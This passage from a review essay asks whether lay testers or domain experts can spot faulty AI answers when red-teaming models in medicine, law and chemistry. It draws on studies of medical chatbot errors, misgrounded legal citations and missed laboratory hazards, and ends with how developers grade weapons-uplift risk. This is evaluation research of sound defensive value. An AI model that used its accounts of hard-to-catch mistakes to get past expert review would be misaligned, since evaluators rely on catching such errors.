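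Bean and colleagues also measured how well people chose among the models' suggestions, which is close to the judgement that red teaming requires. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would give about 34% correct, so the users' judgement added very little.

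Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model gave one of them the correct advice, to seek emergency care. It gave the other ordinary migraine advice, to lie down in a dark room, and that person had no second conversation to compare it with.

A few users handled the model's errors well. Some steered the conversation back after a mistake, and one seems to have withheld a detail to test the model's suggestions against it later. But another user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

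The trial gives developers a reason to involve lay people in elicitation. Their incomplete and leading questions brought out failures that complete scenarios did not. Neither exam questions nor patients simulated by a language model predicted those failures, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases. But the participants mostly failed to recognise the errors they had brought out, so someone with medical knowledge would need to read their conversations.

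The trial did not test clinicians using the chatbots, so it cannot show how much better they would have done. Bean and colleagues point to earlier research in which doctors who used a language model also performed worse than the model alone. The data are from 2024, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. A newer model might ask better questions and make up for some of what users leave out.

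### What clinicians find when they do the testing

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 80 people worked in teams that combined clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical staff. They wrote 376 prompts based on clinical work, such as planning treatment, summarising notes and writing to patients. Six reviewers with medical training then reread the replies. According to Stanford University's page about the project, two reviewers read each reply and a third settled disagreements.

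The reviewers judged 303 of 1,504 replies (20.1%) inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4 and 20.4% for GPT-4o, which the researchers tested after the event. About half of the inappropriate replies contained factual errors, a third showed bias, and just under a quarter could have harmed a patient. GPT-3.5 responded appropriately to 81 prompts where at least one later version did not. The faults tended to be "subtle and time-consuming to verify", even for these reviewers.

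*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop of 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background, at a 2024 conference on machine learning in healthcare. The organisers put at least one clinician in each group and asked for realistic requests that well-meaning users might make, with no tricks. In about two hours, the groups found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful replies.

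Two to four months later, the organisers retested each prompt on the model that had first given the bad reply. The fault returned in 8 of 9 cases for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 12 of 17 for GPT-4o and 3 of 6 for Mistral 7B. They also gave GPT-4o 14 prompts that had produced bad replies from other models, and only 4 led to the same fault. A list of prompts that once produced harmful replies is therefore a poor test of whether a model is still dangerous.

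Neither exercise shows how often models give bad medical advice in ordinary use. The workshop's participants recorded only the failures, so a failure rate can't be calculated. Chang and colleagues counted every reply, but their 20.1% figure applies to prompts written to expose weaknesses. Laypeople didn't judge the same replies in either exercise, so nobody knows how many of the faults they would have caught.

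### Which of these faults could a lay reader have seen?

The published examples still allow an informed guess. They fall into four groups, based on what a reader would need to spot the fault.

| What the reader needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attention and common knowledge | A pregnancy that lasts three months; "improvement" between two copies of the same X-ray; a letter announcing a cancer diagnosis, to be left in an office lobby |
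| A search and some patience | Real scientific papers cited for claims they do not support; invented illnesses of famous people |
| A second answer to compare | A plan for pain relief that appears when the patient is white and disappears when the patient is Black |
| Clinical knowledge | A heart attack ruled out on the strength of one test; a knee replacement for pain that probably starts elsewhere |

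The pregnancy error comes from a prompt about a patient whose last period began on 1 September. GPT-3.5 said the due date was 280 days later, then calculated it as 30 November. Anyone who knows that pregnancy lasts about nine months would catch this, despite the orderly arithmetic. In the workshop, a participant gave GPT-4o the same image of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described a significant improvement. A layperson looking at both images could see that they were identical.

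A reference that doesn't support its claim takes more work to catch. Chang and colleagues' reviewers checked three papers that GPT-4 had cited in support of its advice on a patient's bone pain. All three existed, and GPT-4 had named the right journals, but none supported the advice, and one compared treatments for depression. A lay tester who searched for the titles would find them and might stop there. To see the problem, the tester would have to read the papers and understand what they were about.

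Bias can be invisible in a single reply, even to a clinician. Chang and colleagues found bias by changing only a patient's race, gender or name and comparing the results. For patients who had fallen, the plan included pain management when they were white but not when they were Black. A lay tester could run that comparison and notice the difference, but it might take a clinician to judge which plan was right.

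An answer can look entirely logical and still contain an error that takes clinical knowledge to spot. One prompt asked whether a woman with chest pain might be having a STEMI, a type of heart attack named after a raised segment in the heart's electrical trace, when her trace showed no such rise. GPT-4 answered no, which sounds true by definition to a lay reader. The clinical reviewer pointed out that the rise can take up to 12 hours to appear, so a patient whose trace doesn't show it may still be having a STEMI.

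In a similar case from the workshop, a user told GPT-4o to act as a joint-replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain and pain shooting down the back of her leg. The model favoured a total knee replacement. The clinicians thought she probably had sciatica, a nerve problem, or an inflamed pad of tissue in front of the knee, and they thought none of these justified the operation. A lay reader would see a thorough answer that even listed the surgical risks of her smoking and diabetes.

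Balazadeh and colleagues gave the 32 prompts a total of 35 labels for the type of fault. Fifteen are for incorrect or missing medical knowledge, wrong priorities, or fixation on a misleading detail, as in the knee case. A lay reader would probably miss most of these faults. Another 12 are for invented details or misread images, some of which a careful layperson could catch.

As in the bromide case, expertise probably helped elicit these failures. Few laypeople would think to ask about an unremarkable heart trace or write a referral in a surgeon's shorthand.

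### When the public objects more than doctors do

Laypeople do not always rate answers more favorably than experts do. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had physicians, health equity specialists and consumers look for bias in the answers that Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, gave to the same 240 questions. Some questions were neutral, while others contained a prejudiced assumption that the model should have challenged.

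Physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and the equity specialists in 22.0%. When the researchers took a majority vote within each group, consumers reported bias more often than either of the other groups. Younger consumers flagged more answers than older ones, and Black consumers flagged more than white ones.

As with hate speech, there was no answer key. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may have brought a wider range of experience, or may have cautiously flagged answers they lacked the knowledge to assess. The result does show that lay readers are not always too trusting. The consumers readily objected when asked about bias, which touches on their own lives, whereas Shekar and colleagues' readers rarely objected when asked whether medical advice was valid.

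The professionals missed some medical errors that involved racial bias. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and white patients' skin differs in thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged it. Most also failed to object when the model recommended older kidney function formulas that adjust for race, although newer ones do not. Consumers did not rate these answers. They might have objected to adjusting for race, but probably would not have known that better formulas exist.

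More experienced evaluators do not always flag more answers as wrong, even when the question is purely factual. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators described as beginner, advanced and expert read the same 70 chatbot answers about medicines and found wrong information in 46%, 33% and 56% of them, respectively. There was apparently only one person at each level, so personal strictness could explain the differences as easily as training. Clinicians also disagree with one another in other studies.

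### What an answer leaves out

The best direct comparison of lay and expert readers, by Agarwal and colleagues, barely addresses missing warnings, which give a reader nothing to look up. Its three types of fault concern what an answer contains or whether it fits the question. None covers an accurate, relevant answer that lacks a vital warning.

Such answers do occur. *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* tested the chatbot's answers about popular over-the-counter medicines. The chatbot scored well for accuracy and safety overall, but 9% of its answers had critical safety omissions, particularly missing warnings about medicines with known risks in pregnancy. People can buy these medicines without consulting a doctor or pharmacist, so a user might never speak to anyone who would supply the warning. ChatGPT-3.5 is now several generations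 old, so the 9% should not be read as a rate for current models.

Omissions were also among the more persistent faults at the 2024 workshop. Clinicians found three prompts that led a model to ignore or omit important information. Each failure recurred on the original model and appeared on at least two others. Three cases are too few to generalize from, but they contrast with the many other faults that appeared inconsistently.

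In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios. GPT-5 scored the replies first, and human reviewers then checked about 10% of them, including every high-risk case. Most of their corrections involved suicidal thoughts, chest pain or drug interactions. GPT-5 had tended to score replies too highly when sympathetic wording masked a missing safety action. For instance, a comforting reply to someone who mentions suicide might never ask whether that person is in immediate danger.

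Feier and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells healthcare AI, and they do not say exactly how many scores the reviewers changed. The judge that made the mistake was a language model, but a lay reader who does not know which safety step to expect could easily make it too.

Length may have a similar effect. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 systematic review, found that AI answers tended to be longer than doctors' and that patients often appreciated the extra detail. Clinicians who checked the answers in the reviewed studies generally found no major harmful errors, although in one study they rated a few answers as potentially harmful. Patients are right to value a fuller explanation, but they can't tell from the amount of detail whether it includes the warning that matters to them. In Shekar and colleagues' study,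 readers rated low-accuracy AI answers 3.77 out of 5 for completeness, slightly higher than doctors' answers.

Laypeople would catch some omissions more easily if a clinician first listed what a safe answer must include. A lay tester could then check whether a reply about ibuprofen in pregnancy contains a required warning, just as a contestant at DEF CON could check a fact against Wikipedia. But a crowd is most useful for asking questions that nobody foresaw, and the clinician's list would not cover those.

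## In law, can non-lawyers tell sound advice from unsound?

Legal advice often names its sources, so a lay reader can look them up. But a statute or court judgment can exist and concern the right subject without supporting the advice, and looking it up may then only make the reader more confident in that advice.

A brief literature search found no study that gave the same flawed legal answers to lawyers and laypeople, as Agarwal and colleagues did in medicine. The evidence in law is therefore indirect. Researchers have measured how often legal AI tools give wrong answers, which advice laypeople would act on, and what laypeople leave out of their questions. Courts have also recorded some errors that lawyers and the public failed to catch.

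### How an answer can cite real law and still be wrong

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should ask whether a legal claim has "warrant". A claim has warrant when its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the user's situation, is current on the relevant date, and carries as much authority as the answer implies. The same sentence with the same citation can therefore be sound advice for one person and unsound for another.

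The main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The limit is 60 days, because Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure applies when a federal agency is a party. An answer that says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) looks sound because that rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. Someone who read this wrong answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a person who had lost to a private company and believed the limit was 60 days could file on day 50, when it was too late.

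A lay tester who looked up the cited provision would find the 30 days there and probably approve the answer. A careful one might read on and find the exception in the next paragraph. Other exceptions are in a different statute or a later judgment, and lay testers won't look there unless they suspect an exception.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways a legal answer can fail. Some of the examples below are theirs, and others come from commercial tools that Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025).

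| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules that nobody wrote |
| The source does not support the claim | A judgment cited for recognising players' rights in what they made in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing the game company's announcement |
| The source has less authority than the answer implies | A dissenting judge's opinion presented as the law |
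| The law is from the wrong place | A California trial order applied to a housing dispute in British Columbia |
| The law is out of date | A test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022 |
| The rule is for another stage of the case | A trial court's standard for awarding legal fees, presented as an appeal court's standard for changing them |
| The answer accepts a false premise | An explanation of why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, which she in fact joined |
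| The answer is too certain | A 30-day deadline for a claim over broken heating, given to a tenant who has not said where they live |

A search would expose the invented paragraph and the false premise about Justice Ginsburg. Anyone who realises that housing law varies by place could also object to the tenant's deadline. Most of the other faults take some legal training to see. For example, a lay reader who opened the Second Life judgment would find the words about players' rights in it, but might not know that a court's description of a company's announcement is not part of the court's decision.

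To try out their scheme, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three short answers to each of six questions: a confident answer, a refusal and a careful answer that stated its conditions. None of the answers named an invented source, yet five of the six confident ones failed the test of warrant. A check for invented citations can therefore miss bad advice. Because the researchers wrote the faults into the answers deliberately, the results don't show how often real models give such advice. They also did not test whether lay or expert readers would notice the faults.

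### How often legal research tools went wrong

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell AI tools that search a database of legal documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised that this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, produced "hallucination-free" legal citations.

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these tools between March and May 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose ones they knew the tools would fail. Graders with legal expertise assessed every answer by hand. They marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, and "misgrounded" if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it correctly said that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage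 but cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The graders marked refusals and correct answers without a source as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Incorrect or misgrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About one in six |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | About one in three |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About one in six |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were incorrect or misgrounded. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, so it had more chances to make a mistake and readers had more to check.

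A fourth person regraded 48 of the answers using only the written instructions, without seeing the original grades. The two sets of grades matched on 41 answers (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two raters, was 0.77, compared with 0.55 for Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers, whose task was more subjective. Even with legal expertise and detailed instructions, the graders disagreed on about one answer in seven.

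The questions were deliberately hard, and 22 had a false premise, so the error rates do not describe everyday use. The rates are also more than two years old, and the tools were changing during the study. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender describes the same kind of fault in the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis. Asked about temporary insanity in Missouri, a tool might cite a real case that "does not say what the AI assistant said it says". This is one lawyer's experience, so it does not show how common the problem still is.

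A newer paper, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), tested general chatbots instead of products for lawyers. In early 2026, the researchers gave 60 contract disputes under Indian law to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Meta AI and Perplexity. On the 20 questions about forming a valid contract, the chatbots scored between 80% and 100%. On ten that focused on a 2018 change in the law, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%.

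The chatbots also rated their own confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7% of the 60 cases, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The prompt required them to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which probably made them sound surer than usual, and ten questions are too few to rank the chatbots. But the result fits the account of legal warrant, since a superseded rule can sound as authoritative as the rule that replaced it.

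### Checking one citation, step by step

One of Lexis+ AI's answers concerned drivers who cannot produce identification. It stated that police may make a limited search of the car for a hidden wallet, described a case called *Arturo D.* in which a court had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*. To find the fault, a reader has to go through several steps:

1. Look up *Lopez*. It is a real judgment of the California Supreme Court, and it concerns the right subject. A tester who stops here will approve the answer.
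2. Read the judgment. It discusses *Arturo D.*, so someone skimming for a mention of that case will find one and may take it as confirmation.
3. Separate what the court decided from the background it described. In *Lopez*, the court overturned *Arturo D.*
4. Work out which decision counts. Both came from California's highest court, so the later one replaces the earlier one.
5. Compare the decision with the answer. Lexis+ AI had cited, in support of a rule, the very case that ended it.

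A driver who trusted this answer might not challenge an unlawful search. Under Magesh and colleagues' definitions, the answer is incorrect rather than misgrounded, because the rule it states is no longer law, but a reader has to take the same steps to catch a misgrounded citation. Magesh and colleagues consider errors of this kind potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because the errors are harder to spot.

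A persistent layperson could complete these steps. The judgment is public, and a reader who reached the end would probably understand that the court had changed its mind. But a lay tester would need a reason to keep reading after verifying the citation, and would need to read every other source cited in the answer just as thoroughly.

Even people with legal training need to read closely to find faults in legal text. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. None of the models produced a judgment that was consistent, logical and based on the right provisions. At first glance, the judgments looked formally correct and well written even to the expert jury, which found the faults when it evaluated the texts in detail. The researchers worry that non-experts would simply rely on such judgments.

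### Which advice would laypeople act on?

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with a total of 288 UK residents. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on the discussion site Reddit. ChatGPT-4o answered each question, and so did one of three lawyers, each a specialist in one of those fields.

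In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine of the AI's answers and nine of the lawyers', and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one. Only half of them knew who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the test with 78 new people, none of whom knew who had written the answers.

| | AI advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
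| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People were significantly more willing to act on the AI's advice when they did not know the source. The difference was small, at half a point or less, and was not significant when they knew the source.

In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely each answer was to have come from a lawyer or an AI. They could tell the two apart slightly better than chance. Given one randomly chosen answer from each source, a participant had on average a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's answer as more likely to be from a lawyer, compared with 50% for guessing.

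None of this measures whether people can detect errors. Schneiders and colleagues did not grade the advice for accuracy, and they call for legal experts to do so. The AI's answers may have been better, in which case people were right to prefer them. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), the human expert scored below every AI model on a legal advice task.

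One published pair of answers shows what the missing grades might have revealed. A man had blocked a road after getting stuck on a speed bump, and received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted this name and explained that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break a traffic order for a particular road. The two answers describe different offences, and a lay reader could not tell from their style which one to believe.

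Writing style may explain some of the preference for the AI's answers. They averaged 124 words, against 170 for the lawyers' answers, but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complicated language for good advice, although they did not test this.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that the form of legal advice matters. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined how Reddit users handle legal advice from AI. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked other users to assess the advice before they acted. Others acted on advice only because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them.

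Comparing models is sensible, but it fails when they share a mistake. On the ten questions about India's amended law, the three chatbots gave 12 wrong answers between them, so at least two were wrong on the same question. Someone who consulted only those two about it would have had less reason to doubt either.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement with her employer. If the allegation is true, she trusted the chatbot over a professional who could have checked its advice.

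### What laypeople leave out of their questions

Lay testers may also struggle with elicitation in law, because they don't know which facts matter. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared eight undergraduate law students with eight undergraduates who had no legal background. Each read about 50 real Chinese civil cases, with two minutes per case. They then wrote from memory to an imaginary legal assistant, describing the case as the person suing would and asking whether the claims would succeed.

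The researchers chose cases that depended on two disputed points, and two legal experts identified the key fact for each point. The table shows how many of those facts the students included.

| | Laypeople | Law students |
|---|---|---|
| Both key facts | 224 of 400 questions | 317 of 400 |
| One key fact | 97 | 59 |
| Neither | 79 | 24 |
| Share of all key facts included | 68.1% | 86.6% |

Laypeople left out at least one key fact in 44% of their questions, and the law students did so in 21%. The laypeople's questions were only slightly shorter, so they seem to have included facts that mattered less instead.

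Each group had only eight people, so even with 800 questions, one or two forgetful students could have moved the averages noticeably. The task also tested memory, and law students may find it easier to remember legal facts from a stranger's case, whereas people with a real dispute know their own story well. Practising lawyers might have done better than the students. The result supports the idea that legal knowledge helps people ask the right question, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

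Zhang and colleagues then gave the incomplete questions to three language models, GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, and had a fourth model classify the replies. Only 4% to 7% of the replies included a statement that necessary information was missing, and 34% to 41% went straight to a prediction of the outcome.

In one question, a farmer had taken a neighbour's sheep after it ate his crops. The police mediated, and the two signed a document. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field, and the farmer asked whether he could sue. Kimi-K2.5's reply was "Yes, you can absolutely sue her for the 4,500 RMB loss." The reply included no question about what the document said, although the farmer might have signed the cornstalks away.

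As in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, such omissions are partly useful because they expose failures that a complete question would not. But a tester who doesn't realise that the document matters will see a clear, encouraging answer and have no reason to flag it. Lay testers are also less likely to supply the decisive facts that would test whether a model applies the law correctly. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) similarly argues that people who represent themselves in court ask the questions most likely to produce errors and are the least equipped to notice them.

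### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate UK list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases a month earlier.

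Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the database held 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026, about 60% involving self-represented people and 40% involving lawyers.

That split doesn't measure how well each group spots errors, because a detection rate requires a known number of flawed answers. The database contains only errors that the filer missed or ignored and that a court later wrote about. It leaves out invented cases that people caught before filing and those that nobody noticed.

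The split also can't be used to work out how often each group makes the mistake, because nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI. If self-represented people filed ten times as many such documents as lawyers did, a 60:40 split would mean that courts reported the problem nearly seven times as often per document among lawyers.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors for a court or an opponent to prove, since a search will show that the case does not exist. A tool that cites real cases for the wrong points could lower the count and still give bad advice. The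 database also records misrepresented cases, but someone first has to read the judgment and notice the error.

The counts do show that legal training doesn't guarantee that someone will catch an error. Lawyers account for forty per cent of the US cases, or more than 400, and in many of these the lawyer could have found the problem by searching for the name of a case. These lawyers had the skill to check and a professional duty to do so. A developer that hires lawyers as red-teamers should therefore require them to read the sources, and pay them for the time it takes.

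## In chemistry, who can judge whether an answer is dangerous?

A reader judging a chemistry answer can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. For example, a reader might approve a chatbot's suggestion to use two cleaning products together on a stubborn stain, even though the mixture gives off a toxic gas. A reader might also report a serious threat in a reply that mentions nerve agents and lethal exposure but contains only information found in an encyclopaedia.

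A lay tester who judges replies by their alarming vocabulary can both miss dangerous replies and flag harmless ones, and the false alarms create more work than they might seem to. If 10 of 1,000 replies would help an attacker, a tester who flags five of them and 10% of the harmless replies produces 104 flags, 99 of them false. A specialist then has to read all 104 to find five dangerous replies, and the other five are still among the 896 that the tester approved.

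Those numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that all their crowdworkers could judge the answers to their own chemistry questions, but did not test this. None of the studies below gave the same chemistry answers to chemists and lay readers, so none provides a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for lay people. There is less evidence than in medicine, and most of it concerns trained people and language models.

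### How much do trained people know about laboratory safety?

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions about safety in chemistry, biology and physics laboratories. For most of them, experts picked key facts from authoritative guidance, such as the US workplace safety regulator's. GPT-4o then drafted questions and replaced the weaker wrong options with more plausible ones. At least two experts checked each question. The experts were mainly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers with at least three years of laboratory experience. A university safety team advised on which topics to cover.

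Fifty students and researchers, ten of them in chemistry, each answered 25 of the questions without looking anything up. They averaged 65.5%, and the best scored 83%, about the same as GPT-4o.

Guessing among four options earns 25%, so the average overstates what people knew. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 65.5% gives a k of about 0.54, which suggests that these trained people knew only a little over half of the answers from memory. This estimate is rough, since people can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

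Zhou and colleagues point out that laboratory workers usually review the safety rules before an experiment. They believe that experts with reference works could get nearly everything right, although they did not test this. A developer that asks a chemist for a quick verdict on a chatbot's safety advice may therefore get a much worse judgement than one that pays for the time to check it.

Lay people might do better on this material than expected. The experts labelled about half of the questions "easy", meaning school-level knowledge is enough, and GPT-4o still got 13% of those wrong. An attentive lay tester could have caught some of its mistakes. But no lay people took the test, and experts may overestimate what school-leavers know.

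Some of the answer key is also open to dispute. One question asks why it is crucial not to distil a solvent until the flask is dry. GPT-4o answered that explosive compounds may form from the residue. Zhou and colleagues marked this wrong because the residue's decomposition into hazardous by-products is a more general risk. Yet standard advice about ethers, a common family of solvents, warns of explosive residues, and plenty of chemists would defend GPT-4o's choice. When several risks are real, experts have to decide which matters most, and they may not find the answer in a reference book.

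### Which hazards did the models miss?

Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options, but a real answer about chemical safety may omit it. Zhou and colleagues also described 404 laboratory scenarios and asked 15 language models to list the hazards in each. Another model, o3-mini, checked the lists against hazards that experts had approved. The researchers reviewed more than 200 of o3-mini's verdicts and found no errors.

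No model named more than 70% of the hazards on average. The table shows the models' average scores for each kind.

| Kind of hazard | Share that the models named |
|---|---|
| Present even when everyone works correctly | 70% |
| Contamination or other harm to the surroundings | 64% |
| The most likely accidents | 56% |
| Improper use of equipment | 53% |

The models did worst on hazards that depend on what people do, and they were weaker in chemistry than in biology or physics. The best model scored 86% when asked what would follow from a particular unsafe action, so the models could often recognize a danger once someone had pointed to it.

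In one scenario, students heat flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o warned of fire in several different ways but left out burns from hot containers and the harm from breathing the vapour. The repeated fire warnings make these omissions harder to notice, because a lay reader would see a list of serious, true warnings and might well conclude that the answer was cautious.

Long lists also inflated some models' scores. GPT-4o-mini scored highest for naming hazards, at 68%, because it listed more of them. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name the same number, the larger GPT-4o scored higher. Someone who judges safety advice by the number of warnings would also overrate models that list more.

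All 19 models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so these scores do not describe current models. *PolyReal* (2026), a newer test based on the work of polymer scientists, includes an example of a subtler fault. OpenAI's o3 correctly identified the main hazards in a laboratory but invented some of its evidence. It seems to have assumed there was a heating device because safety literature often mentions them together with reactors. A user might search for the imaginary heater and overlook a real hazard. A tester who checked only whether the overall warning was right would approve the answer.

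For some emergencies, a judge can compare an answer with official guidance. *ChEmREF* (2025) tests advice on responding to accidents with hazardous materials. Its grader, GPT-4o, receives the guidance and labels each answer correct, partial or incorrect, depending on whether it covers the important points. Extra information is acceptable if it is accurate. A lay tester with the same guidance could probably find many omissions, but might struggle to tell whether extra information was accurate. The guidance would also be little help with a question like the one in the bromide case, which did not involve responding to an accident.

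### A convincing plan that does not make the molecule

An early experiment with chemistry software shows how much a judgement based on presentation can differ from a chemist's. In *ChemCrow*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to 13 tools, including a program that predicts chemical reactions. They compared this system, also called ChemCrow, with GPT-4 alone on tasks such as planning how to make a medicine or explaining a reaction.

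People scored the answers from 1 to 10. A separate copy of GPT-4 also graded them, in the role of a chemistry teacher with two students. The scores below come from an early version of the paper, which covered 12 tasks.

| Judge and criterion | ChemCrow | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| People, for correctness | 9.25 | 4.79 |
| People, for completing the task | 9.62 | 6.87 |
| GPT-4 as teacher | About equal | About equal |

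For a later version, Bran and colleagues used 14 tasks and a panel of four chemists. They shuffled the answers and rewrote ChemCrow's in the style of an ordinary assistant, so that the chemists could not easily tell which system wrote them. One task had no scores because ChemCrow identified the molecule as explosive and stopped. On the other 13, the chemists preferred ChemCrow overall, especially on the harder tasks, while the GPT-4 evaluator tended to favour GPT-4 on its own.

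One task was to plan how to make a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction. GPT-4 proposed a long route that included unnecessary steps and did not lead to the catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a single step, which the chemists rated highly. But the evaluator gave GPT-4 the better grade and praised its answer as "well-organized", with "a deep understanding of organic synthesis". Bran and colleagues concluded that the evaluator rewarded fluency, confidence and the appearance of completeness.

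The evaluator's instructions explain part of the disagreement. Under the early version of the prompt, the evaluator graded how clear the reasoning was and whether the answer addressed the whole problem, but was not told to check the chemistry. A human grader with those instructions might also have given a high mark to a neat but impossible plan. Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow and helped choose the tasks, so the size of its lead may not be typical.

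GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its failure as a grader is weak evidence about newer models. It is also not a lay person, but a lay reader would have to judge the catalyst plan by the same features GPT-4 did, its orderly structure and its use of the right sort of words.

Even the chemists needed help to read the answers. Bran and colleagues converted molecule names into drawings for them, and some of GPT-4's answers took considerable interpretation. The names often did not match the reactions described in the text. Someone who cannot picture a molecule from its name cannot notice such a mismatch.

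ChemCrow sometimes made fluent errors even when its tools gave correct results. Bran and colleagues asked it the same question about two catalysts five times. Its software returned the right products each time, but in two of the runs ChemCrow misread the notation for one product and wrongly explained the difference between the catalysts. A reader who saw only one of those two answers would see a tidy explanation based on correct software output.

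### What developers ask experts about weapons

An expert who assesses a reply's potential for deliberate misuse has to judge whether it is correct, whether it is complete and how much it adds to public sources. A detailed plan with one impossible step may be useless, and a correct plan may omit the only difficult part. A reply can also be correct and complete but only repeat a textbook that any library holds. A sensible grading scale would give no credit for detail until the chemistry is right. Lay readers are likely to give credit for detail even when the chemistry is wrong, because detail is easy to see.

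Lay testers can still judge whether a model refused a request. That is enough for much of the usual testing, which relies on requests such as "tell me how to build a bomb". *SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that such requests take very little knowledge to understand. But a lay tester may see nothing wrong with a request in technical language, and a partial answer is harder to assess than a refusal.

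AI companies have used specialists for this work for several years. OpenAI had outside experts test whether GPT-4 could help with chemical and other weapons before its 2023 release. By 2026, Anthropic was sorting its models by two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second.

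The two thresholds require different judges. A specialist can assess help with a known weapon by comparing the reply with established chemistry. For a new weapon there may be nothing to compare it with, so the judge has to predict whether an untried idea would work. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, the company kept the model below the second threshold because it still made enough "hard-to-catch mistakes". Those mistakes are reassuring only if someone catches them during testing. A judge who missed them would overrate the model, but assuming they were there without finding them could lead a judge to underrate it.

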